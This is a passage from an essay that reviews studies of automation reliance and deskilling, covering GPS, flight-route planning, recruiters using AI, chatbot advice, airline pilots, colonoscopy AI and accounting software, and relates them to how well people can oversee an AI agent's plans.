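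The largest study here found no relationship between relying on GPS and navigation performance. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, surveyed about 820 adults in the United States on how much they relied on GPS, using a slightly shortened version of the questionnaire from the Montreal study. Participants then played a mobile game in which they studied a map, closed it and steered a boat to several goals in order. The researchers expected people who relied more on GPS to take longer routes, but the estimated association was close to zero and very slightly in the opposite direction. This result is particularly relevant because planning a route from a remembered map is closer to judging a plan than pointing at a landmark is. But the questionnaire covers only the past month, so it could miss the effects of long use.

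Older drivers show a similar split between confidence and ability. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, those who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. One possible explanation in the paper is that they had developed their skills before GPS became common. If so, the result is some evidence that GPS doesn't erode existing skills, but it leaves open whether people who have always relied on GPS develop them.

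Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came closest to a direct test in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. They gave 17 people smart glasses with GPS for three months, while 16 others walked without any such device, and tested everyone before and after in a virtual city. The two groups did not differ in how well they later found their way there without a map. The researchers did find weaker links between the hippocampus and some other brain regions in the GPS group, but they had checked about 60 connections on each side of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. They also assigned people to groups by their readiness to wear the glasses, not at random. The glasses group averaged only about 15 hours of walking or cycling with the guidance on, which is little compared with years of daily use.

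Most wayfinding experiments measure people while the GPS is still running, so they can't show whether people have lost skill. Miola and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly tested how people plan routes and make decisions after using GPS, which is the part of navigation most like an overseer's work.

### Guidance that leaves the route to the user

A navigation aid can point people towards the destination and let them work out how to get there. In *Rethinking GPS navigation* (2021), Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues tested one such aid, Microsoft's Soundscape app, on the company's campus. Users chose their own paths while listening through headphones to a continuous clip-clop that seemed to come from the direction of the destination. The app added a higher "ting" when they faced roughly the right way.

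Fifty-three employees and interns looked for five places on the campus, such as a basketball court and a hidden door. The researchers randomly assigned each person either the sound or spoken turn-by-turn directions. Both groups walked about the same distance, roughly 2.3 kilometres, but people with the sound took more varied routes.

Among interns who had been there for less than three weeks, those who had followed the sound later pointed from the starting point to the five places with an average error of 17 degrees, compared with 37 degrees for those who had followed turn-by-turn directions. From a spot they had not pointed from before, the errors were 34 and 51 degrees. When the interns marked the places on a blank map, those who had followed the sound were off by an average of 86 metres, and those who had followed directions by 178 metres. The difference between the two groups was much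 smaller among employees who already knew the campus, presumably because they had little left to learn.

Clemenson and colleagues attribute the benefit to people making their own decisions. But users could also hear which way the destination lay throughout the search, which is much of what the pointing test measured. The study didn't ask anyone to plan a new route afterwards. The researchers had calculated that they needed 80 participants but had fewer, and the interns' improvement from before the search to after it did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two kinds of guidance.

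Navigation aids can impair spatial memory even when they leave the route to the user. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a 2013 experiment by Gardony and colleagues in which an aid that gave people only the distance and direction to their target still impaired their spatial memory, apparently by dividing their attention. Leaving the route open can also disadvantage the people who most need help. In Takahashi and Ishikawa's *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, people with a poor sense of direction tended to walk further when given only an arrow towards the destination.

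## How a proposed plan changes the way people judge plans

When a storm blocks a flight's planned route, the crew and the airline's dispatchers have to find another. They weigh fuel, time and comfort against the chance that the storm will not move as forecast. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how pilots make this decision when a computer proposes the new route. The experiment is small and more than thirty years old, but it comes much closer to testing long-term judgment than puzzles or pointing tests do, because a route that starts well can lead into worse weather later.

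### Three ways to reroute a flight

Thirty commercial pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They used a program that showed the aircraft on a map of the United States, the current storms and those forecast for an hour later, and the fuel and arrival time for up to four routes. The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version.

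In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and altitude. In the on-request version, they could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. In the automatic version, as soon as the case began, the computer proposed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. Pilots using this version could still request other routes or sketch their own. All three versions gave access to the same weather data.

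After about an hour and a half of training, the pilots worked through four cases in the same order, thinking aloud as they went. For each case, they had to decide what the aircraft should do. Those with the automatic version heard that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own. Out of ten pilots in each group, these numbers took the computer's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, passed the storm on the same side:

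| Case | What the computer proposed | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reasonable route close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The more efficient side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | A poor route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | The slightly shorter side of an isolated storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The pilots in the sketching group never saw the computer's route, so their results show how often pilots made the same choice on their own.

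### Looking closely at one junction

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too high to fly over blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took that route, which turned south again close to the edge of the storm. Six of the ten pilots who could only sketch their own routes stayed further north. Four of those ten also worked out a southern route in detail before deciding, which none of the other 20 did.

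Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single navigation point, where sketchers had to choose between continuing east and turning southeast towards the destination. To choose, they zoomed in, and the enlarged map showed that the southeastern leg passed close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

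Pilots with a computed route did not have to choose a leg at that point. They mostly looked at the finished route on the national map, checked the fuel and arrival time, and saw nothing wrong. One asked the computer for a route, noted that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. From the record of his thinking, he does not appear to have considered a change in the weather.

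Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this, because it describes what the pilots did without explaining why they failed to question the forecast. The same objection applies to "automation bias" when people use the term as an explanation. In Layton and colleagues' account, building the route made pilots look at the place where the forecast mattered most, and reading a finished route did not. One explanation for the conference-scheduling experiment is similar, and in both cases a warning to be careful might not lead people to look in the right place.

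The engineer reading the migration plan is in a similar position. If she had written it herself, she would probably have had to find out what uses the old tables before scheduling their deletion. When she reads "delete old copies" in a finished plan, she has no particular reason to check what uses them.

Even the researchers overlooked the problem in Case 1. They had predicted that computed routes would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not expect it in this case. They concluded that they had made the same mistake as the pilots who used the automatic version.

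Pilots in Case 1 judged a plan less thoroughly when they had not built it, but the case does not show that they were worse off, because none of the routes was a bad choice. Sketching also had a drawback, as two of the sketchers left the original route later than they should have and would have burned more fuel.

### When the computer had noticed the wind

Case 2 shows more clearly how a computed route can help. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north.

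Three of the sketchers never displayed the winds, and neither did seven of the ten pilots with the on-request version in this case. Nine of those ten pilots still chose the better side. The computer had included the wind in its calculations, so scoring only the final routes would credit these pilots with judgment that the computer had supplied.

Sketching made pilots look closely at individual legs of a route, but it also made whole routes slow to compare. There were many ways around the storms, and a pilot clicking from point to point could try only a few. In a later case, two sketchers each made six attempts before settling on a route. For a problem like this, a tool that searches the options quickly can improve decisions even if people think less.

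### A forecast treated as fact

The researchers designed Case 3 so that the computer would propose a poor route. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the computer suggested an eastern route through a gap between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. The computer did not account for that possibility because it treated the forecast as certain. If pilots relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the computer suggested a western route that the researchers considered much better.

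Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with three of those with the on-request version and one of those with the sketching version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That is accurate, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large between two groups of ten would still appear about three times in ten. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it. The records of what the pilots said and did are better evidence than the totals.

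Those records show that nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five sketchers and three in the on-request group, so they don't seem to have accepted the computer's route blindly. Several looked at the computer's eastern route and then produced a western alternative. They rejected it because it ran into moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and went back to the eastern route because they had no other option. They never checked the eastern route for a worse fault. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

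The failure in Case 3 differs from the one in Case 1, where pilots with a computed route did not explore alternatives in detail. In Case 3, the pilots explored alternatives, but after rejecting one, they returned to a proposal they had tested less strictly. A researcher who measured thoroughness by counting alternatives would have rated the automatic group highest.

Building a route by hand did not always prevent a poor choice either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route picked, at each navigation point, the leg that seemed to stay clear of the nearest storm, and he never compared east with west as whole routes. When the researchers asked him later, he too said that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. Going leg by leg had helped pilots in Case 1 because the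 danger lay next to a particular leg, but in Case 3 a series of sensible choices could still produce a bad route.

The two pilots who changed their minds afterwards evidently had the knowledge to recognise a better route, but they did not use it well during the task. The study therefore supports the mildest of the possible harms, which is judging less well while the tool is on. It did not test for lost skill.

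Case 4 limits how far the findings generalize. An isolated storm was near Dallas, and the computer proposed passing it to the north. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group agreed, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. A third of all the pilots preferred to pass to the south, which would take about three minutes longer and use 2% more fuel but keep them out of the storm's likely path. This case had only a few plausible routes, and the first one a pilot sees may matter less when the others are easy to think of.

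### Dispatchers and military planners

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help revise flight plans from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes this study, in which the team examined when computed routes help dispatchers and when they do harm. Smith, McCoy and Layton returned to the subject in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), where "brittle" describes a program that works well in the situations its designers expected but fails in others. According to a summary in Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's *Weasel*, computed routes made people better on average at finding efficient flights but sometimes led them to choose unnecessarily risky ones. The harm seemed smaller when people had explored the problem before they saw the computer's answer.

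Hayes and colleagues tested whether this held for military planning. An officer who plans an attack must first imagine how the enemy might arrange its forces. The researchers' program, Weasel, lists every arrangement that fits the officer's assumptions about the terrain and the enemy's units and habits. Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force each listed possible arrangements for three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel's list was badly incomplete because it left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

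Participants used a different procedure for each scenario. In two, they wrote their own list first, then saw Weasel's and could switch to it or revise their own. In the other, they saw Weasel's list before writing anything. Two evaluators with Army experience scored the lists from 1 to 10 and agreed closely.

The lists were better on average with Weasel's help. Most of the gain went to people with less than six years of experience, whose lists became about as good as the experts'. Average quality did not fall even in the scenario where Weasel's list was incomplete. But five people repeated Weasel's omission, compared with one who made it without help. Three of the five were experts, out of only five experts in the study. The paper is inconsistent about how many people repeated the omission, as it also gives the number as three.

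Writing their own list first did not seem to protect them. Four of the five had done so before they saw Weasel's, roughly what one would expect if order made no difference, since two of the three procedures began that way. Only one person had made the omission in a list written by hand, so if the count of five is right, at least three people apparently had a more complete list and gave it up.

The numbers are tiny, and Weasel proposed possibilities to consider rather than a single course of action. This kind of mistake is still relevant because the flaw in the engineer's migration plan is also an omission. A reviewer can notice a missing item only by knowing that it should be there, whereas a pilot can see a storm beside the route by looking at the right part of the map.

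### Better advice and less checking

Pilots in the flight-planning study did not know how often the computer would be wrong. The cost-benefit account predicts that if they had known, they would have checked it less as it became more reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua turned this prediction into a mathematical model and tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate can accept the AI's recommendation or make an effort to find out the right answer. Like the engineer, she makes the effort only if preventing mistakes gains her more on average than the effort takes away. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point and the effort subtracts 0.1. If the AI's recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong, she checks it and is always right. If an improved AI lowers that chance to 8%, she accepts the recommendation without checking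 and is wrong 8% of the time. The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, even though she weighs her effort sensibly. This result assumes that checking always reveals the right answer. In the pilots' case, nobody could check whether a storm would move.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on math ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

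Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight more under their assigned condition, with feedback after each. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

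Recruiters followed the 75% AI on about 53% of applications, the 85% AI on 74% and the nearly perfect one on 85%. They spent about 20 seconds on an application without AI, 19 seconds with the 85% AI and 30 seconds with the 75% AI. The less accurate AI seems to have made recruiters look longer. The 85% AI barely changed how long they looked, although the paper's title suggests that good advice made them less attentive. The number of clicks to reveal more information hardly differed between the groups.

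The extra time did little to improve their decisions. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74% with the 85%-accurate AI. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua's main result, that recruiters did better with the less accurate AI, comes from a second measure that also accounts for how confident they were (p ≈ 0.05).

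Collins doubts that this result would replicate. He also points out that the instructions described the two AIs with slightly different wording as well as different percentages, so it is unclear which difference people were reacting to. His larger objection is that the 85% AI would have done much better without a recruiter. People who were right 72% of the time on their own had little to gain by overruling it, unless they could tell which recommendations were wrong.

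Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters followed wrong recommendations, but his averages allow a rough estimate. A recruiter follows the AI when both are right or both are wrong. If the AI is right on a share A of the applications, the recruiter is right on a share R, and they agree on a share F, then both are right on

(F + A + R − 1) / 2

of them. For the 85% AI, that is (0.74 + 0.85 + 0.74 − 1) / 2, or about 0.67. The recruiters were right on 0.74 of the applications in total, so the AI was wrong and the recruiter right on about 0.07 of them. The AI was wrong on 0.15, which means that recruiters followed its wrong advice about half the time.

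By the same calculation, recruiters seem to have followed the 75% AI's wrong advice only about 6% of the time and rejected about 30% of its correct recommendations. It is hard to believe that people who misjudged more than a quarter of the applications on their own caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes, especially since the instructions described those mistakes as close calls. This is another reason to treat the comparison between the two AIs with caution.

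HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* applies the study to agents that do multi-step work. The study is only loosely relevant to such agents, because a decision about one applicant had no effect on the next. It found that people follow a more accurate AI more often, which is believable and unsurprising. Whether this makes the final decision worse depends on how many of the AI's remaining errors people could have caught. An expert judging a plan may be able to catch more than these recruiters could.

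### Following an answer that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow wrong advice from a modern chatbot. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", their term for cases where the person keeps thinking about the problem.

In three experiments, participants answered seven short questions that tend to produce a quick, wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

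In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71% right when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

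The fall from 46% to 32% is strong evidence that wrong advice did harm, because access to the chatbot and the timing of its errors were both randomized. The 80% is harder to interpret. People chose when to consult the chatbot, perhaps mainly on questions they found difficult. Many people also give the same wrong answer on their own. Someone who worked out an answer of ten cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. Layton and colleagues' objection to "overreliance" applies to "surrender" too, because the term describes an outcome and the experiment did not record how people reached it.

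People who reported more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave limited people to 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy in general but did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad.

The third experiment had 450 online participants. For each correct answer, about half of them received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and they learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

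But payment and feedback also improved people's own reasoning. On a single question without the chatbot, the group given both got 64% right and the other group got 42%. When the chatbot was wrong, the scores were 46% and 31%. Compared with answering alone, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group, so payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

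Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. An employer can pay an overseer for good decisions, as Dell'Acqua paid his recruiters, but quick feedback is much harder to provide for a long plan. Shaw and Nave's participants learned within seconds that they had trusted a wrong answer, whereas the engineer must approve the migration before anyone can know whether Friday's invoices will go out.

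## Which skills experienced professionals lose

The pilots, recruiters and chatbot users had the tool available when they made their judgments. Deskilling, by contrast, would persist after the tool was removed. Which skills fade first matters for oversight, because a pilot whose manual flying has weakened may still notice that a route is unsafe, while one who flies smoothly but has lost track of the route may not.

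### Flying by hand and keeping track of the flight

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both kinds of skill in 16 working Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. The crew enters the whole route into this computer before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point to the next.

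In a NASA simulator, pilots first flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them which way to steer, and then by hand without it. They did not make reliably more errors with less automation during the arrival and approach. But when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the steering display, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

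The researchers then took away the flight computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had practised extensively in their early training. Nearly everyone could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but four pilots then read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and failed to descend to it. Seven of the 16 misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway has to give up the landing, and six climbed away on the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

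Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots still remembered how to work the equipment. The pilots made their serious errors when they no longer consulted the chart, worked out where they were or decided what had to happen next. Those tasks are close to look-ahead, although the pilots were following a published plan and did not have to judge whether it was good.

Unequal practice may not fully explain why one skill held up better than the other. None of the pilots ever practised navigating by beacon alone, while 11 sometimes flew by hand with the steering display on. But only two sometimes practised without the display, and the group still flew well without it during the arrival and approach. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. Those pilots' handling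 of the controls also held up well, while their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position deteriorated. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike.

Nobody had measured the 16 pilots' navigation when they were younger, and the experiment had no comparison group who flew without automation. Some of the errors might have occurred anyway, since most of the pilots had never flown to the test airport and the copilot had been told not to point out mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the contrast between steering and navigating than of how much skill the pilots lost to automation.

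### Noticing a fault and working out what it means

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns of them. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, five pilots never looked at the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did look also strayed. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

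Seven pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

These pilots mostly noticed what their instruments showed but struggled to work out what it meant and what would follow. An engineer supervising an AI agent might likewise notice on Wednesday that the migration tool has skipped a table, but fail to work out what that will do to Friday's invoices. But instrument faults are rare with or without automation, so the pilots may never have been much better at diagnosing them.

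### Following along with the automation

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as what was coming up), or something unrelated. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 20% of their answers when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56.

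Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots can keep their navigation skills by following along mentally while the computer navigates. Airlines already expect this. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, for example, the crew is supposed to make a rough calculation of its own. On their account, years of automation do little harm to pilots who keep track of where the aircraft is and what it should do next, but much more to those who program the route and then think about something else.

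The correlation fits that account but doesn't establish it. With 16 pilots, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers measured mind-wandering only during the test, not over the preceding years, so a pilot who was tired or bored that day could have drifted off and made mistakes without having lost any skill. Mind-wandering had no reliable relationship with steering errors, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a practised pilot can steer with little thought. Researchers could test the account better by asking some pilots to follow along closely for several months and then comparing them with pilots who had carried on as usual.

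If the account is right, it gives some hope for suggestion interfaces, because engineers can follow along by reading each suggestion and predicting what it will do. But a log of accepted suggestions would not distinguish them from engineers who accept suggestions without paying attention.

### Nine weeks of flight-planning calculations

Casner's pilots had used automation for so long that nobody could say how skilled they would have been without it. Volz (2018) addressed this problem with random assignment in *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University. Volz and thesis supervisor Michael Dorneich later published the work as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*.

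The participants were 59 students who had never planned a flight, of whom 46 completed all five sessions. They learned to calculate headings, speeds, flight times and fuel with a hand-held circular slide rule that pilots use, and began the experiment once they could complete a practice test without errors. They then came in every two weeks to answer six questions. One group always used the slide rule. Another used a tablet that did the calculations in the three middle sessions, and a third alternated between the two. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. These were the average percentages of correct answers:

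| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating | 75 | 90 (tablet) | 45 | 95 (tablet) | 47 |
| Tablet in between | 78 | 95 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 37 |

Between the first and last sessions, accuracy fell about twice as much in the tablet group as in the group that always worked by hand (p = 0.045). But in the last session, the differences in accuracy between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance.

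Accuracy fell both among the students who alternated and among those who always worked by hand. The two groups ended up about equally accurate, although the students who alternated used the slide rule in three sessions instead of five. Alternating also kept the work from feeling harder. Students rated their workload after each session, and the average in this group was 3.9 at both the start and the end, while in the tablet group it rose from 4.2 to 5.7. The tablet group took about ten minutes to finish the last session, compared with seven for the group who always worked by hand.

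Much of the decline was probably ordinary forgetting. The group who always worked by hand lost 20 percentage points in the first two weeks, before automation could have eroded most skills, and then barely changed. Volz deliberately gave no feedback, so the students may have been practising their mistakes. The experiment suggests that using the tablet is a poor substitute for practice, but because no group stayed away between the first and last sessions, it can't show that using the tablet is worse than doing nothing.

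It is also better evidence about beginners and arithmetic than about professionals and planning. Before the experiment, Volz interviewed experienced pilots, who described something closer to oversight. They said they let software produce the exact figures and made a rough estimate in their heads to check that the figures were plausible. They thought calculation and estimation were the skills most likely to fade. An engineer makes a similar check when a tool predicts that copying customer records will take ten minutes and she knows it should take hours. The students only had to produce answers, so the experiment does not show whether they had become worse at spotting wrong ones.

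### Pilots who had stopped flying

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that airline pilots returning after a long break had no particular trouble with planning. If anything, their planning held up better than their other mental skills. The study tested 24 pilots: eight who were flying regularly, eight who had been away for six to twelve months, and eight who had been away for one to two years. Each flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven parts. The researchers paused the simulator to ask the pilots what they were thinking, then classified what they said and did.

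Pilots' ability to collect information, combine it and estimate appeared to suffer most from time away from flying. Pilots who had been away often knew which figure they wanted but could not remember where in the flight computer to find it. They also took five to eight seconds longer to act on a request from air traffic control during the climb. Pilots varied a good deal in how well they planned and predicted, but this was mostly unrelated to how long they had been away. Half of the pilots made mistakes when programming the computer to circle at a given point, and those who flew regularly were not noticeably better.

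Much of the disagreement with Casner's study may come from a difference in what the pilots had stopped practicing. Casner's pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and had lost practice only at what the automation did for them. Lubold's returning pilots had lost practice at everything, including operating the automation, so their trouble navigating its screens is unsurprising. People who work with AI suggestions every day are more like Casner's pilots, because they stay fluent with the tool while relying on it for part of their thinking.

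There are other reasons not to conclude that planning is durable. With eight pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. The trip was also routine, with no equipment failures. Chambers's puzzle solvers looked much further ahead when they knew the route, and experienced pilots may similarly have planned from memory. Even so, planning did decline in one part of the trip. While preparing for departure, pilots who had been away gave less thought to terrain, weather and what they would do if they had to abandon the take-off.

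Planning also depends on the skills that faded. Eleven of the pilots who had been away flew the trip again about five months later. Five of them agreed to air traffic control's request during the climb, and three of those five misjudged how fast they would have to climb to meet it. Those three could still weigh the request and decide, but they based the decision on the wrong climb rate.

The pilot studies suggest that steering skills hold up better without practice than the ability to keep track of the flight and estimate what it will do, but they don't show that planning fades faster than other mental skills. An overseer whose knowledge of a system is out of date could therefore reason carefully about a bad plan and still approve it.

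### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The pilots' automation followed rules that engineers had written. For modern AI, the most widely discussed evidence comes from the colonoscopies in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the drop in how often doctors detected precancerous growths (adenomas) without AI.

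Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, they used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the system with 648 done without AI in the three months after. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

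Lack of practice seems unlikely to explain a decline this fast, because the doctors had been qualified for an average of nearly 28 years and still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who come to rely on AI are less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If so, the doctors had picked up a habit of waiting for the AI's marker and could presumably drop it.

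The patients and the working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In those examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference could be chance, but a working detection system should have raised the rate, as randomised trials generally find. Either a few months of exposure had weakened the doctors so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had lowered the rate for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues also report that rates fell most at the clinics where they had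 been highest at the start, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. That would be a reasonable exchange, and it is what people hope for when they hand small steps to an AI so they can think about larger ones. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

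The main contrary evidence comes from a Japanese hospital, where Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even when the AI was off, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. Three years is a much better test of lasting harm than three months, but this study was also observational, covered only one hospital, and had developers of the AI system on its team.

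*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, complicates this good news. It points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers, and suggests that the AI draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Although the patients were matched, those examined without AI may have had more serious disease. The comparison also can't show whether doctors have lost skill, because it measures what they do while the AI is on. Still, it shows the weakness of counting examinations that find at least one adenoma. In Poland, the share of such examinations fell while the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although there were too few of them to rule out a modest decline.

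*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a larger American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at clinics for military veterans. The study found that AI raised detection among strong and weak doctors alike. This does not resolve the disagreement, because the result is for doctors using AI and doesn't show whether their own skill changed.

Even a confirmed decline would be weak evidence about whether planning fades first, because these studies measure whether a doctor notices something while it is on the screen. A colonoscopist also has to decide which growths to remove and when the patient should return, which are decisions much closer to long-term judgment.

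### An accounting firm without its software

The accountants Lenharo describes worked for one company, where software automated the accounts for fixed assets (machines, buildings and other things a business uses for years). Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over its expected life, so a mistake in the first year can carry into all later accounts. In this respect, their work is more like judging a long plan than spotting a growth is.

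*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described how accountants found they could no longer carry out the process after managers replaced the software with a less automated system. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, this caused major problems for clients. One accountant told the researchers that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

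*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the team's later paper on the case, explains how this could happen to competent people. As the accountants relied more on the software, they came to assume that all was well, so they paid less attention to it, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. All three weakened their understanding of the work, which gave them more reason to leave it to the software. The explanation resembles Casner's, except that the accountants' attention faded over years and the whole organisation accepted this.

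Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't object to losing obsolete skills, such as changing gear by hand in a car. They see a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in. A pilot still has to know where the aircraft is, and an accountant still has to know whether the figures make sense. Casner's results are therefore still a concern, even if one could argue that navigating by radio beacon is obsolete. People who oversee AI agents are in the same position as the pilot and the accountant, because they are accountable for work they didn't do themselves.

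The case study is persuasive evidence that the accountants lost understanding, but much weaker evidence of why. Nobody tested them before the software arrived, and any company that replaces an important system during a reorganisation can expect some confusion. The researchers based their explanation on a single firm, although they checked it with other professional accountants. They also count skills that people never developed as a form of erosion, and accountants who joined after the software was in place may never have learned the process.

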